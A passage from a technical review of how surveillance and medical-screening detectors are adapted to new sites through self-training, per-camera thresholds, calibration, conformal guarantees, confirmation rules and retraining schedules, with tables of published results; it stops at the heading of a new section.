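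AP cannot show whether self-training reduces misses without adding false alarms. Ashraf and colleagues measured this more directly, although on mammograms rather than camera footage. Their teacher-student method adapts a breast-lesion detector to images from other clinics and machines. A large medical model supplies additional pseudo-labels during training, and the method gives more weight to classes that the detector tends to confuse. The table shows how many lesions the detector missed before and after adaptation, with the threshold set to allow about the same number of false positives per image. Both tests started from a detector trained on DDSM, a set of scanned film mammograms.

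| False positives per image | INBreast, unadapted | INBreast, adapted | RSNA, unadapted | RSNA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 19 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| 0.30 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 13 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| 1.00 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 19 | 1 of 19 |

Adaptation reduced misses by one or two lesions at the stricter settings and made no difference at the loosest. With so few lesions, any of these differences could be due to chance. In a third test, from RSNA to INBreast, both detectors missed the same number of lesions at 0.30 false positives per image, and the adapted detector missed one more at 0.50.

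The experiment is further weakened as evidence for a site because Ashraf and colleagues adapted the detector on the same images they later used for testing, though without their labels. A site needs a detector that works on footage it has not yet recorded. They also describe the method as source-free, but mention labelled source images when describing the adaptation training. The false-positive rates are also far above those of an alarm system. At 5 frames a second, even 0.05 false positives per image would amount to 21,600 per camera-day. Still, Ashraf and colleagues compare the two detectors at roughly equal false-positive rates, as a site should.

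### Adding a few labels

If self-training entrenches misses, a few human labels might correct them. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, tested this at Amazon Robotics with four source-free methods. They labelled a random 1% to 10% of the target images and added an ordinary training loss on them, leaving the self-training unchanged. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose by 1.7 to 18.3 points over self-training alone. With one method, labelling 5% of the images raised AP from 53.7 to 58.7.

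They then tried ten ways of using the same labels to improve the pseudo-labels or control the training. Some adjusted the score threshold for each class. Others used the labelled images to learn which of the teacher's rejected boxes contained real objects, then restored similar boxes elsewhere to recover missed objects. None of the ten consistently did better than simply training on the labelled images, and their benefit generally shrank as the number of labels grew.

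For a site with Justad's 9,000 frames per camera, 1% would be 90 frames. Labelling them takes a few hours at most if the scene is not crowded, and a person can mark objects that both the detector and the tracker missed. Some of the labelled frames should stay out of training, because they are needed to check whether self-training has improved the detector or made it worse, as four of the six existing methods did on Scenes100.

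## Adjusting thresholds, zones and confirmation rules

Labelled fine-tuning and self-training both change the network's weights. An operator can also keep the weights fixed and change how the software handles the boxes the network outputs. These changes need no training and take effect as soon as the operator saves them. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Setting | Data it needs | How soon it works | Misses it can cause |
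|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold per camera, class or hour | Ordinary footage to count false alarms, real or staged events to count misses | Minutes, once the footage exists | Objects that score below the new value |
| Ignored zone | One image from the camera | Minutes | Anyone inside the zone |
| Size limit | The height in pixels of a person at a few known distances | Under an hour | Distant, crouching or half-hidden people |
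| Confirmation over several frames | Video of past false alarms and of events | Minutes | Objects seen briefly or detected only now and then |
| Second model | None to start, labelled alarms to test it | Days, mostly for installation | Real objects that the second model rejects |
| Human review | Instructions and example clips | As soon as staff are available | Real events that a reviewer dismisses or sees too late |

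A lower threshold can recover some missed objects. Zones and confirmation rules usually only remove alarms, so they cannot recover an object the detector missed.

### What moving a threshold can repair

In the earlier two-curve example, scores at the new site followed N(0.5, 1) for background frames and N(3, 1) for frames with an object. To bring false positives back from 0.62% to the original 0.135%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 3.5, which is 3 standard deviations above the new background mean. That is also half a standard deviation above the object mean, so the detector now misses 69% of objects. At the source site, it missed 16% at the same false-positive rate. No threshold at the new site can match both of the source error rates, because the two curves overlap more there.

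The outcome is different if the site shifts both curves equally. Suppose background scores now follow N(1, 1) and object scores N(5, 1). The old threshold of 3 gives 2.3% false positives, but raising it to 4 restores both original error rates. A new threshold therefore helps most when a site's images shift the scores up or down without making background and object scores overlap more.

Detection scores differ between cameras. *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Historical Appearance Matching and Scene Adaptive Detection Filtering* (2018) found a high average score in a scene from a fixed camera and a low one in a bright street scene from a moving camera, and it adapts the threshold to each scene. But the average score over unlabelled boxes is a risky guide, because it also falls when a scene produces many weak false detections, which call for a higher threshold. Classes can also need separate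 thresholds, although *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) observes that object detectors generally used the same threshold for every class.

A threshold that limits false alarms is easy to set from ordinary footage. An operator who wants at most one false alarm per day can run the detector on a week of video, check that no real event occurred, group the detections into alarms and sort these by their highest score. A threshold just above the eighth-highest score would have let seven alarms through. Measuring misses requires footage with the object in it.

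### Local thresholds in breast screening

Some of the best-measured cases of local threshold setting come from breast screening, where software scores X-ray images for signs of cancer. Radiologists use "recall rate" for the share of women they call back for more tests. This section uses "call-back rate" instead, to avoid confusion with a detector's recall.

A 2023 study led by Clarisse de Vries tested Mia, a commercial program, on the images of 55,916 women from the screening service around Aberdeen. With the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have called back 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% the service had called back. The vendor then used 16,204 local examinations to choose a new threshold, which revealed that software updates to the X-ray machines also affected Mia's call-back rate. Four machines had been updated at different times during the study, and the rate jumped on each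 one at the update. Monthly rates were 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. Mia had not changed, and the update did not harm the human readers' accuracy. The vendor set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 and 0.4319.

The table shows the results for the 45,444 women whose images were not used to choose the thresholds. The screening service had found 303 cancers among them.

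| Reader | Called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds removed about 16,000 call-backs but missed 21 more cancers. This is a large improvement for most purposes, but it still reduces false alarms by accepting more missed detections. According to the University of Glasgow, international guidelines on AI in radiology have cited the study, and a follow-up trial with 660,000 women was due to start in autumn 2025.

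Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's program at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. They had chosen its thresholds using images from about 2016. In the two services that ran the sites, the program called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the program within two percentage points of the human reader's rate. The human reader then called back 4.7% of women in both services. The program met the target in one service, at 6.7%, but fell only to 10% in the other.

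The program's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it could still separate cancers from healthy tissue and mainly needed a different threshold. The whole test contained only 73 cancers, however. Kelly and colleagues expect that larger changes in how the images are made may require retraining. They set the new thresholds by call-back rate because the outcomes were not yet known. A camera site could use alarms per day in the same way, but neither rate measures how many cases the detector misses.

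Different machines can also need different thresholds. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied another commercial program to 22,673 Swiss examinations. They first chose the best single threshold, 23 on a scale of 0 to 100, and then the best threshold for each machine.

| Machine | Flagged, threshold 23 | Cancers found | Flagged, own threshold | Cancers found |
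|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens (own threshold 37) | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE (own threshold 30) | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips (own threshold 16) | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Overall, with separate thresholds, the program flagged 12.7% of examinations instead of 18.6% and found two more cancers. It still performed poorly on the Philips machine, where radiologists working without it had found 94.3% of cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few images from that machine and suggest that it should perhaps not be used with some machines. They had too few cancers to test the thresholds on separate data, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

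This evidence comes from mammography rather than camera surveillance, but mammograms are far more standardized than images of a car park. If a software update can triple the call-back rate in mammography, an operator has good reason to recheck thresholds after a camera's firmware, lens or exposure settings change.

### Score calibration

A score is calibrated if it equals the probability that the detection is correct, so that 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 contain the object. Detector scores are often miscalibrated. To correct them, developers collect boxes, label each as right or wrong, and fit a function from the score to the observed fraction of correct boxes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which follows the data more closely but requires more data.

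Suppose boxes that score 0.5 are correct 80% of the time at the entrance camera and 20% of the time at the yard camera. After separate calibration, their scores become 0.8 and 0.2, so a given threshold means the same thing on both cameras. Within one camera and class, either method keeps the boxes in the same order, apart from ties. Calibration therefore makes the threshold easier to choose but doesn't change the available trade-offs.

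Calibrated scores also let an operator state the trade-off directly. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, define λ as the number of false alarms someone would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping a box with probability p of being correct costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is the better choice when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

The software keeps every box with at least a 1% chance of being real when λ = 99, but only those with at least a 50% chance when λ = 1.

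The fitted function depends on the data used to fit it, because the same score implies a lower probability where objects are rarer (see the earlier section on object frequencies). Bad weather can also make a detector worse in ways that calibration does not fix. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with artificial fog in which isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate.

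### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Sandireddy, whose fire and smoke results appeared in the first section, chose thresholds by a method that guarantees a miss rate. It needs only images that should raise an alarm. The detector scores n of these calibration images, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the k-th lowest, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

α is the highest acceptable miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 images and α = 5%, k is 5. If the next real fire resembles the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It falls below the fifth-lowest calibration score with a probability of at most 5%.

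Conformal risk control, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced, extends this from a single hit or miss to any bounded error measure that can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious. Taylor and colleagues use the share of objects missed in each image. They take the highest threshold τ that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(τ) is the average share missed on the n calibration images. The added 1/(n + 1) treats the unseen image as a complete miss. With one yes-or-no alarm per image, 99 images and α = 5%, R can be at most 4.04%. That allows four misses and gives the same threshold as Sandireddy's rule. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend the method to two successive steps, so that a threshold chosen first can support a second guarantee on the boxes and classes.

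For a 5% miss rate with the highest-score rule, Sandireddy's typical threshold was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other, so the common default of 0.5 was too high for both. The guarantee covers the average over all fires and smoke, and it held overall. However, the two detectors caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of smoke-only images, and faint smoke is often the earliest sign of a fire. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can give a miss rate slightly above 5%.

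The method needs at least 19 positive examples (n) when α = 5%. With fewer, k is zero and the software has to raise an alarm on every image. A 1% target needs at least 99. An operator who wants separate 5% guarantees for ten cameras, two classes and four times of day has to set 80 thresholds, which takes at least 1,520 examples. Collecting that many is possible for people and vehicles. For guns, only staged or borrowed footage could supply enough examples, and the guarantee would then apply to guns as they appear in that footage.

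Adjusting the threshold also cannot recover objects for which the detector proposes no box. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states that the most cautious setting must itself meet the target. If the detector proposes no box in 6% of fire images, the only way to miss fewer than 5% is to raise an alarm on every image.

### Why the guarantee lapses at a new site

The argument that the new image is equally likely to take any place in the order assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration images and the new image together does not change their joint probability. A different site breaks this condition. In the two-curve example, object scores at the source site follow N(4, 1), so a threshold of 2.36 misses 5% of objects. At the new site, object scores follow N(3, 1), and the same threshold misses 26%.

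Taylor and colleagues tested a large YOLO detector on images taken from cars. With a threshold that limited misses to 20% on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. New thresholds for the night images brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for any alarm system. The guarantee does not limit false detections. On another set of images from bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions led to 25.1% misses in fog, while separate thresholds for each condition kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with at most 6.2 false detections per image.

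An old threshold can fail at a new site even when the AUC there is good. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied car detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They chose a threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections per frame below 10%. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain, even though AUC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. Wrong detections were more common in rain and spread differently across frames, and AUC doesn't reflect either change. The rain scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

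Patel and Jung also note that frames from one recording are not independent. When they counted whole recordings instead of frames, they had too few to show whether any limit of 1% or lower held. At a site, 500 frames of the same courier are much closer to one example than to 500, so calculating with n = 500 gives a much stronger guarantee than the footage supports.

Researchers have tried to weaken the exchangeability requirement. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives less weight to calibration examples that seem unlike the new one. As Taylor and colleagues note, its bound includes the distance between the two distributions, which is unknown in practice. Methods that keep adjusting as data arrive generally offer guarantees that hold only in the long run or in a relaxed form, according to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). An operator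 can avoid both problems by recalibrating on examples from the new site, if any are available.

### Ignored zones and size limits

A threshold applies to the whole image, but many false alarms come from one place. An operator can draw a zone around a television, a poster or a busy road beyond the fence, and the software discards any detections inside it. This stops those false alarms the same day without affecting detection elsewhere in the view. But the software also ignores people who enter the zone, and if someone knocks the camera sideways, the zone covers the wrong area.

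The effect of an exclusion zone depends on which point of a detection box the software tests. If it tests the centre, a zone over a wall poster also hides a person standing in front of the poster. If it tests the middle of the bottom edge, roughly where the feet are, it still counts the person, whose box ends on the floor outside the zone, and ignores the figure on the poster, whose box ends on the wall inside the zone.

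Zones can also follow people. *SHOP* (2022), a system for detecting small objects in people's hands, estimates each person's pose and marks an area extending 18 centimetres around the wrist. It keeps a detection box if enough of the box overlaps such an area or if the detection's score passes a second, higher threshold. The higher threshold preserves confident detections of real objects that the overlap rule could remove by mistake. A gun on a table, or in a hand that the pose software failed to find, must still pass the higher threshold to be kept.

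A size limit drops boxes too small or too large to be the object at that distance. It works best when it varies over the image, because a box 43 pixels high could be a person at 40 metres but not at 5. Sandireddy's rule of ignoring boxes below 0.1% of the image had little effect at a threshold of 0.5. But when he required a miss rate of 1%, the rule raised false alarms from 9.2% to 19.1% of empty images for one detector and from 6.9% to 21.9% for the other. It had removed the boxes around some tiny real fires, so the threshold had to fall almost to zero for other boxes to flag those images. On a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the same limit would discard the person at 40 metres, whose box of about 43 by 17 pixels covers 0.035% of the image.

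### Confirmation over several frames

Many false detections last for a single frame, so software can wait until an object appears in several frames before raising an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.001 per frame and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 5 frames a second, that is about one false alarm per camera every six years. If each false detection instead has a 0.9 probability of persisting to the next frame, the chance is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00081, only slightly lower than for a single frame.

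The persistent errors form about 43 runs per camera-day, each counted as a separate alarm, and 35 of these runs last at least three frames. Requiring a detection to last 30 frames, or six seconds, would leave about two alarms per camera-day. A coat stand that the detector mistakes for a person all evening would still trigger an alarm under any such rule.

Confirmation rules also lower recall. If a detector finds an object in 80% of frames and its misses are independent, the probability that it finds the object in three given frames is 0.8³ = 0.51. Over 20 frames, or four seconds, it almost always finds a person in three frames in a row, but over one second it fails to do so 28% of the time. The loss is greatest for objects that are already hard to detect. If the detector finds a distant person in 30% of frames, a single-frame rule would almost certainly trigger an alarm within four seconds,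 whereas a rule of three in a row would miss that person 69% of the time.

Rules that tolerate gaps between detections miss fewer of these people. *Distributed Intelligent Video Surveillance for Early Armed Robbery Detection* (2024) adds up the last six scores for each class and accepts the detection if the sum passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the scores 0.9, 0, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0.9 add up to 3.3 and pass, although the gun is never detected in three successive frames.

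*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that false alarms for fire fell from 52% to 4%, mainly because of confirmation over several frames, with negligible loss of sensitivity on video. The system also filters candidates by score, size and colour before confirmation, so those filters may account for part of the drop.

The gain was much smaller for *TRIM* (2026), a program that monitors the internal activity of a 3D object detector for signs of error. At a recall of 95%, using eight frames instead of one lowered its false-alarm rate only from 0.826 to 0.774. An operator can find out whether to expect a large or small gain by replaying recorded false alarms and counting how many frames each one lasts.

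### A second model and human review

A second model checks the images the detector flags. It can be larger and slower because it runs only a few times a day. The armed-robbery system sends suspicious frames to a video network on a server, which must confirm the robbery before anyone receives a message. The system catches only the events that both models accept. If the detector finds 95% of events and the second model accepts 90% of those, the system catches about 86%.

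General models that accept images and text need no training to filter alarms. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on frames from wildfire cameras in which smoke had been visible for at least five minutes, along with clear frames. They recognized 51% to 64% of the smoke frames and wrongly reported smoke in at most 2.4% of the clear ones. With a reference frame for comparison, they recognized 55% to 74%, and the highest false-positive rate rose to 6.0%. As filters, they would have removed nearly all the false alarms but also at least a quarter of the real ones. Frames that a smoke detector has already flagged may be easier to classify than this test set, so filters could remove fewer real alarms in practice.

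*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* directly tested a second model as a filter in medicine, applying it to 2,257 examinations that human readers had already called back. Even at a cutoff of 1 on a scale of 0 to 95, the model prevented 30.1% of the unnecessary call-backs but reduced sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%.

A human reviewer can use knowledge that no model has, such as the date of the school play. Review also changes the best threshold, because a false alarm that takes a reviewer 20 seconds does much less harm than one that sends the police, so the operator can accept a larger λ. Staff time limits how many alarms can be reviewed. In the earlier 7,000-camera example, 300 grouped alarms a day would take 1.7 hours at 20 seconds each, while 30,000 ungrouped ones would take 167 hours. Reducing one review task can also add to another. Kelly and colleagues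 estimated that replacing one of two human readers with the program would cut total reading time by 32% but raise the number of readings needed to settle disputed cases by 60%.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and failures have followed human review in schools. Showing reviewers the detector's score can make this worse. Blum and colleagues warn that radiologists who read images from several machines may dismiss a suspicious finding because its score is low, even when that machine tends to give low scores. A guard watching ten cameras, each with a different threshold, could make the same mistake. Hiding the score, or showing a calibrated one, would reduce that risk. To measure how often reviewers dismiss real events, the operator can mix staged clips into the normal alarms without telling reviewers which are staged.

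## How quickly a deployed detector can be updated

Deploying new weights takes longer than changing a threshold, because someone has to notice that the detector has got worse, collect footage, label it, train on it, check the result and send the new weights to the cameras. Training often takes only minutes. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for the camera to record people, weather or whatever triggers false alarms.

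### The parts of the delay

| Stage | What determines its length | Effect of a faster computer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the shift | How often false alarms and real events occur | Small |
| Collecting footage | How often the objects and conditions appear | None |
| Labelling | Number of boxes to draw | None for people, large if a model does it |
| Training | Size of the network and the training set | Large |
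| Checking | Amount of stored video to replay and new video to wait for | Large for stored video, none for new |
| Delivery | File size, connection and number of cameras | Small |

Suppose a camera normally gives one false alarm a day and the rate doubles. If false alarms are independent, a normal week has 14 or more of them only about 1% of the time. A week with 14 is good evidence of a change, but the operator has to wait the whole week for it. The operator then records for a second week, labels 500 frames that each show one person in 1.4 hours, trains for ten minutes and tests the result on a third week. A computer ten times as fast would save only nine minutes of the about three weeks this takes, because nearly all of that time is spent collecting data.

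Reducing missed detections takes even longer. It takes about six months to record 50 real events at a yard with two intruders a week. Pooling footage from ten such yards would shorten this to two and a half weeks, although the camera views will differ between sites.

### Ways of timing an update

| Method | When training starts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off commissioning | Once, after installation | Later changes go uncorrected |
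| Fixed schedule | Every day, week or month | Quiet cameras retrain on little new footage, fast-changing ones too late |
| Data volume | When a camera has collected a set amount of footage | Training starts whether or not accuracy has changed |
| Drift signal | When a statistical test finds a change in the images or predictions | Harmless changes can set it off, and harmful ones may not |
| Every frame | Continuously | Errors can build up before anyone notices |

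Adapting a detector only once, when it is commissioned, is the simplest approach, but a fixed camera's surroundings keep changing. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar and Guan, 2024) describes a species classifier trained on images from 154 places in the Serengeti, plus some early images from each of three other cameras. Between the first and last third of the recordings from those three cameras, accuracy fell from 81% to 52% at one, from 68% to 59% at another and from 88% to 64% at the third.

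Researchers in video analytics had already built systems that retrain repeatedly. Ekya (2022) does so at fixed intervals, while RECL (2023) also stores earlier models and reuses the one that best fits the current images. *ECCO* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small model runs on a device beside the camera. When the camera's images change, the device sends frames to a server, which labels them with a larger model and trains a new small model. The retraining work grows in proportion to the number of cameras, even if the same rainstorm has affected them all.

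This approach uses a lot of computing power. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling, trial runs and training together take 3.3 to 9 times as much as running the model. *Legilimens* (2025) found that Ekya's retraining took a larger share of processor time on smaller hardware, leaving less for the live video. Training on a separate server avoids this competition for processor time but needs a connection to the site.

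Ryu and colleagues also question whether so much retraining is necessary. They used objects cropped from driving videos to compare four retraining systems with DINOv3-S, a small general-purpose vision model whose weights they left unchanged. DINOv3-S averaged 88.8% accuracy, up to 16% better than the retraining systems, and used 47% to 89% less processor time. The retraining systems used an older network, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

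The average also hid a weakness in rare classes. The unchanged model recognized only 54% of trucks and labelled another 41% as cars. Ryu and colleagues argue that live video contains too few rare objects to train on. Retraining more often on the site's own video would therefore not have supplied enough trucks. They instead trained small correction modules in advance on labelled public images, and the first module raised accuracy on trucks to 71.5%.

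Retraining on a fixed schedule improved shoplifting detection on footage from an American store. Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, used ten days of footage from six cameras. Their model detects unusual body movements and learns from customers whose movements it already classifies as normal. They retrained it after every half day (20 updates) or full day (10 updates) of trading, and each update took less than 30 minutes. The retrained models had better AUC values than models trained only once in 91.6% of the comparisons. This figure does not measure how many false alarms staff would have seen.

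### Retraining after a set amount of footage

*YUTELA* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2026) schedules retraining according to the amount of footage. The system ran for 170 hours on 31 existing cameras at a college, a dining and nightlife complex, a public market and an arts centre. A small computer at each site finds people with YOLO26, tracks them and represents each person as a moving skeleton. A separate model for each camera then scores how unusual the movements are. YUTELA retrains only these behaviour models and leaves the object detector unchanged.

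Training starts when a camera has collected about one million frames with a usable human pose. The system keeps only behaviour that the current model labels as normal, which is another form of pseudo-labelling. A central server trains the new model and sends its weights back to the site, so training does not slow the live video.

| Site | Cameras | Trainings in 170 hours | Mean interval between trainings | Mean training time |
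|---|---|---|---|---|
| College | 8 | 9 | 55.0 hours | 4.2 minutes |
| Dining complex | 7 | 59 | 19.4 hours | 7.7 minutes |
| Market | 8 | 20 | 42.2 hours | 6.2 minutes |
| Arts centre | 8 | 13 | 41.0 hours | 4.6 minutes |

The 101 training runs used about 6.6% of one graphics processor's time in total. At the dining complex, the average interval between runs was about 150 times the length of a run, and at the college it was nearly 800 times. Even if someone is always in view, a camera recording 30 frames a second takes more than nine hours to produce a million frames.

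By these intervals, retraining frequency varied about threefold between sites. The number of trainings per camera varied more, from 1.1 at the college to 8.4 at the dining complex, probably because a camera has an interval only after two trainings, and some cameras at the college and the arts centre had none that week. A faster processor would not have updated those cameras any sooner.

Yao and colleagues report no false-alarm or miss rates from before and after retraining. They say they did not test whether the updated models detect anomalies better, because that would have required hand-checked labels for every camera. They also warn that unusual behaviour the model overlooks can enter the training data and gradually come to count as normal. The deployment therefore shows that frequent retraining takes few resources, but not that it reduces errors.

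### Retraining after a drift signal

Rastikerdar and Guan's system, WildFiT, retrains its model on the camera trap itself. Because animals may take weeks to appear at a new site, it builds training images from the empty background, which is available at once. Before installation, the researchers cut animals out of labelled photographs from other places, and the camera's computer pastes them into recent images of the empty scene. It keeps each animal at its original position in the frame, groups herd animals and uses night-time backgrounds for nocturnal species. These rules raised accuracy from 82.9% with random placement to 86.9%.

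Two statistical tests check for drift. One compares the pixels of each new background with those of a recent image from about the same time of day. The other compares the species in at least 100 recent predictions with those at the last training. Both use a 5% significance level, so about one test in 20 should report drift even when the scene hasn't changed.

When a signal suggests that retraining may be needed, WildFiT first measures the classifier's accuracy on images made by pasting animals onto current backgrounds, using the current mix of species. It retrains only if accuracy has fallen below the level reached after the last training. In a replay of 37 days of images from one Serengeti camera, WildFiT ran this check nearly 1,000 times and trained seven times.

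The table shows mean accuracy at new sites in three sets of camera-trap images, two from the Serengeti and one from Enonkishu. All the methods that retrained repeatedly used WildFiT's retraining times.

| Training images | Serengeti 1 | Serengeti 4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site animals, labelled by the classifier | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Site animals, correctly labelled | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
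| Pasted animals, trained once | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Pasted animals, retrained after drift signals | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Training on correctly labelled images from the site helped less than training on images with pasted animals, because some species had hardly appeared at the site. Most of the gain from repeated training came from the background signal, and adding the species signal raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. When only the backgrounds changed, WildFiT was up to 1.5 points more accurate than a fixed schedule with the same number of training sessions. Much of its advantage over training once therefore came from retraining, and less came from the timing.

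WildFiT classifies whole images without drawing boxes. Its accuracy figure also counts an empty image labelled "zebra" and a zebra labelled "empty" as the same error, so the figure does not show how many errors were false alarms and how many were misses. Pasting would also supply boxes for an object detector, but Rastikerdar and Guan did not test one.

In the 37-day replay, each training run took 2.4 to 5.3 minutes on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer that could run inside a camera trap. The whole replay used 11.2 watt-hours, nearly half of it for training. That averages about 13 milliwatts over the 37 days, although the computer draws about 15 watts while it trains. To average so little, the computer must be off almost all the time, with a motion sensor to wake it. A security camera that processes five frames a second around the clock would use far more energy.

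### Adapting on every frame

Test-time adaptation updates a detector while it is running, without labels. It often does this after every image, so there is no wait to collect a batch of footage. Deshmukh and colleagues describe it as established in image classification but barely explored in object detection.

*FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied teacher-student training to RF-DETR. The teacher, which is the working detector, processes two lightly altered copies of each new image. The software merges the resulting boxes, keeps those with scores of at least 0.3 and removes duplicates. The student then takes one training step, in which boxes count for less if its predictions fit them poorly. Finally, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's before the teacher processes the next image.

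Abedi and colleagues adapted a detector in one pass through street images with artificial fog, then tested it on other foggy images. Its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 56.1 to 57.6. The same detector trained on labelled foggy images reached 60.8, so adaptation closed about a third of the gap. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 45.5, apparently with an older detector. Replacing an old detector may therefore help more than adapting it.

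The same process can spread errors quickly. At 5 frames a second, the teacher takes on half of any lasting change in the student's weights within about 2.3 minutes. Consecutive frames also repeat the same mistake. If a yard is empty for eight hours overnight, the detector trains on 144,000 frames with no people in them, and each one lowers the scores of anything that slightly resembles a person. If the first worker to arrive then scores 0.25 instead of 0.6, the software gives that worker no pseudo-label. The miss reinforces itself as it does in ordinary self-training, but within minutes.

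Methods differ greatly in how well they resist such errors. *Continual Adaptation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on COCO photographs with 15 kinds of artificial disturbance, such as noise, blur and snow, presented one after another. The table gives each method's mean AP over the 15 disturbances for Faster R-CNN. These means are recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages include the score on undisturbed photographs for only some methods.

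| Method | What it changes | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 15.5 |
| NORM | Normalization layers, which rescale the features | 15.9 |
| DUA | Normalization layers | 15.9 |
| ActMAD | All weights, to match the source features | 10.5 |
| Mean-Teacher | All weights, by teacher-student training | 14.5 |
| SKIP | Small added modules, only when needed | 20.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Small added modules, with generated weights | 21.6 |

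Both methods that changed all the weights did worse than no adaptation. The two that changed only small added modules gained five to six points, but their results varied with conditions. On real street images, SKIP raised AP from 29.6 to 34.1 in rain at dusk but lowered it from 35.5 to 32.6 on clear nights.

DUA's results varied even more. On computer-generated driving scenes, it raised AP from 13.8 to 22.5 when the weather changed gradually, but lowered it from 35.9 to 27.3 when separate weather conditions followed one another. An operator who did not know how a site would change could not have predicted whether DUA would help.

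*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested EATA, a widely used adaptation method, on image classifiers while class frequencies kept changing. Adaptation collapsed in none of the three runs with cautious updates, but in four of the eight with aggressive updates. Errors tended to rise as the pseudo-labels became concentrated in fewer classes. Adding a correction that limits this concentration prevented collapse in every run. Security cameras also have very uneven class frequencies.

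Models that keep updating do not always collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods, including EATA, on 256 batches of small images with six kinds of disturbance, without ever resetting the model. None showed a lasting decline, and one was slightly more accurate when a disturbance returned. The test was short compared with a deployment, since a camera that updates on every frame at 5 frames a second makes 256 updates in under a minute.

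### Why quick training does not mean quick assurance

A faster computer can shorten part of the check on a new model. One week of video at 5 frames a second is about 3 million frames, which a processor handling 300 frames a second can replay in less than three hours. The replay shows whether the new model avoids the recorded false alarms and still detects the recorded people. It doesn't test the model on weather, objects or behaviour missing from the recording.

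Evidence about rare errors still takes time to collect. By the 3/T rule from the first section, a camera must run for three weeks without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below one a week. At the dining complex's average update interval of 19.4 hours, the system would replace the model being tested on the first day and install about 26 new models over the three weeks. Pooling data from several cameras shortens the wait when they share a model, but each camera in YUTELA has its own.

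WildFiT's accuracy check takes less than two seconds only because it uses images with pasted-in animal cut-outs. The software reserves some cut-outs for testing, so the classifier has not trained on those particular animals. But if the pasting is unrealistic, the training and test images share the same flaw, and the classifier can pass the check and still fail on real animals.

Retraining can also shift the detector's scores, just as moving to a new site can. If distant people now score 0.45 instead of 0.6, the detector misses them at the old threshold of 0.5. The operator therefore has to recheck the threshold after each update, using examples of real or staged events.

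A slower release avoids some of these problems. Staff can run the new model beside the old one, with the new model's alarms turned off, and compare the two. They can also keep the old weights on the device in case the new ones fail. Frame-by-frame adaptation makes this comparison difficult because the weights change during the test. The operator can freeze them, but the result then applies only to the frozen version.

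## What site adaptation can damage

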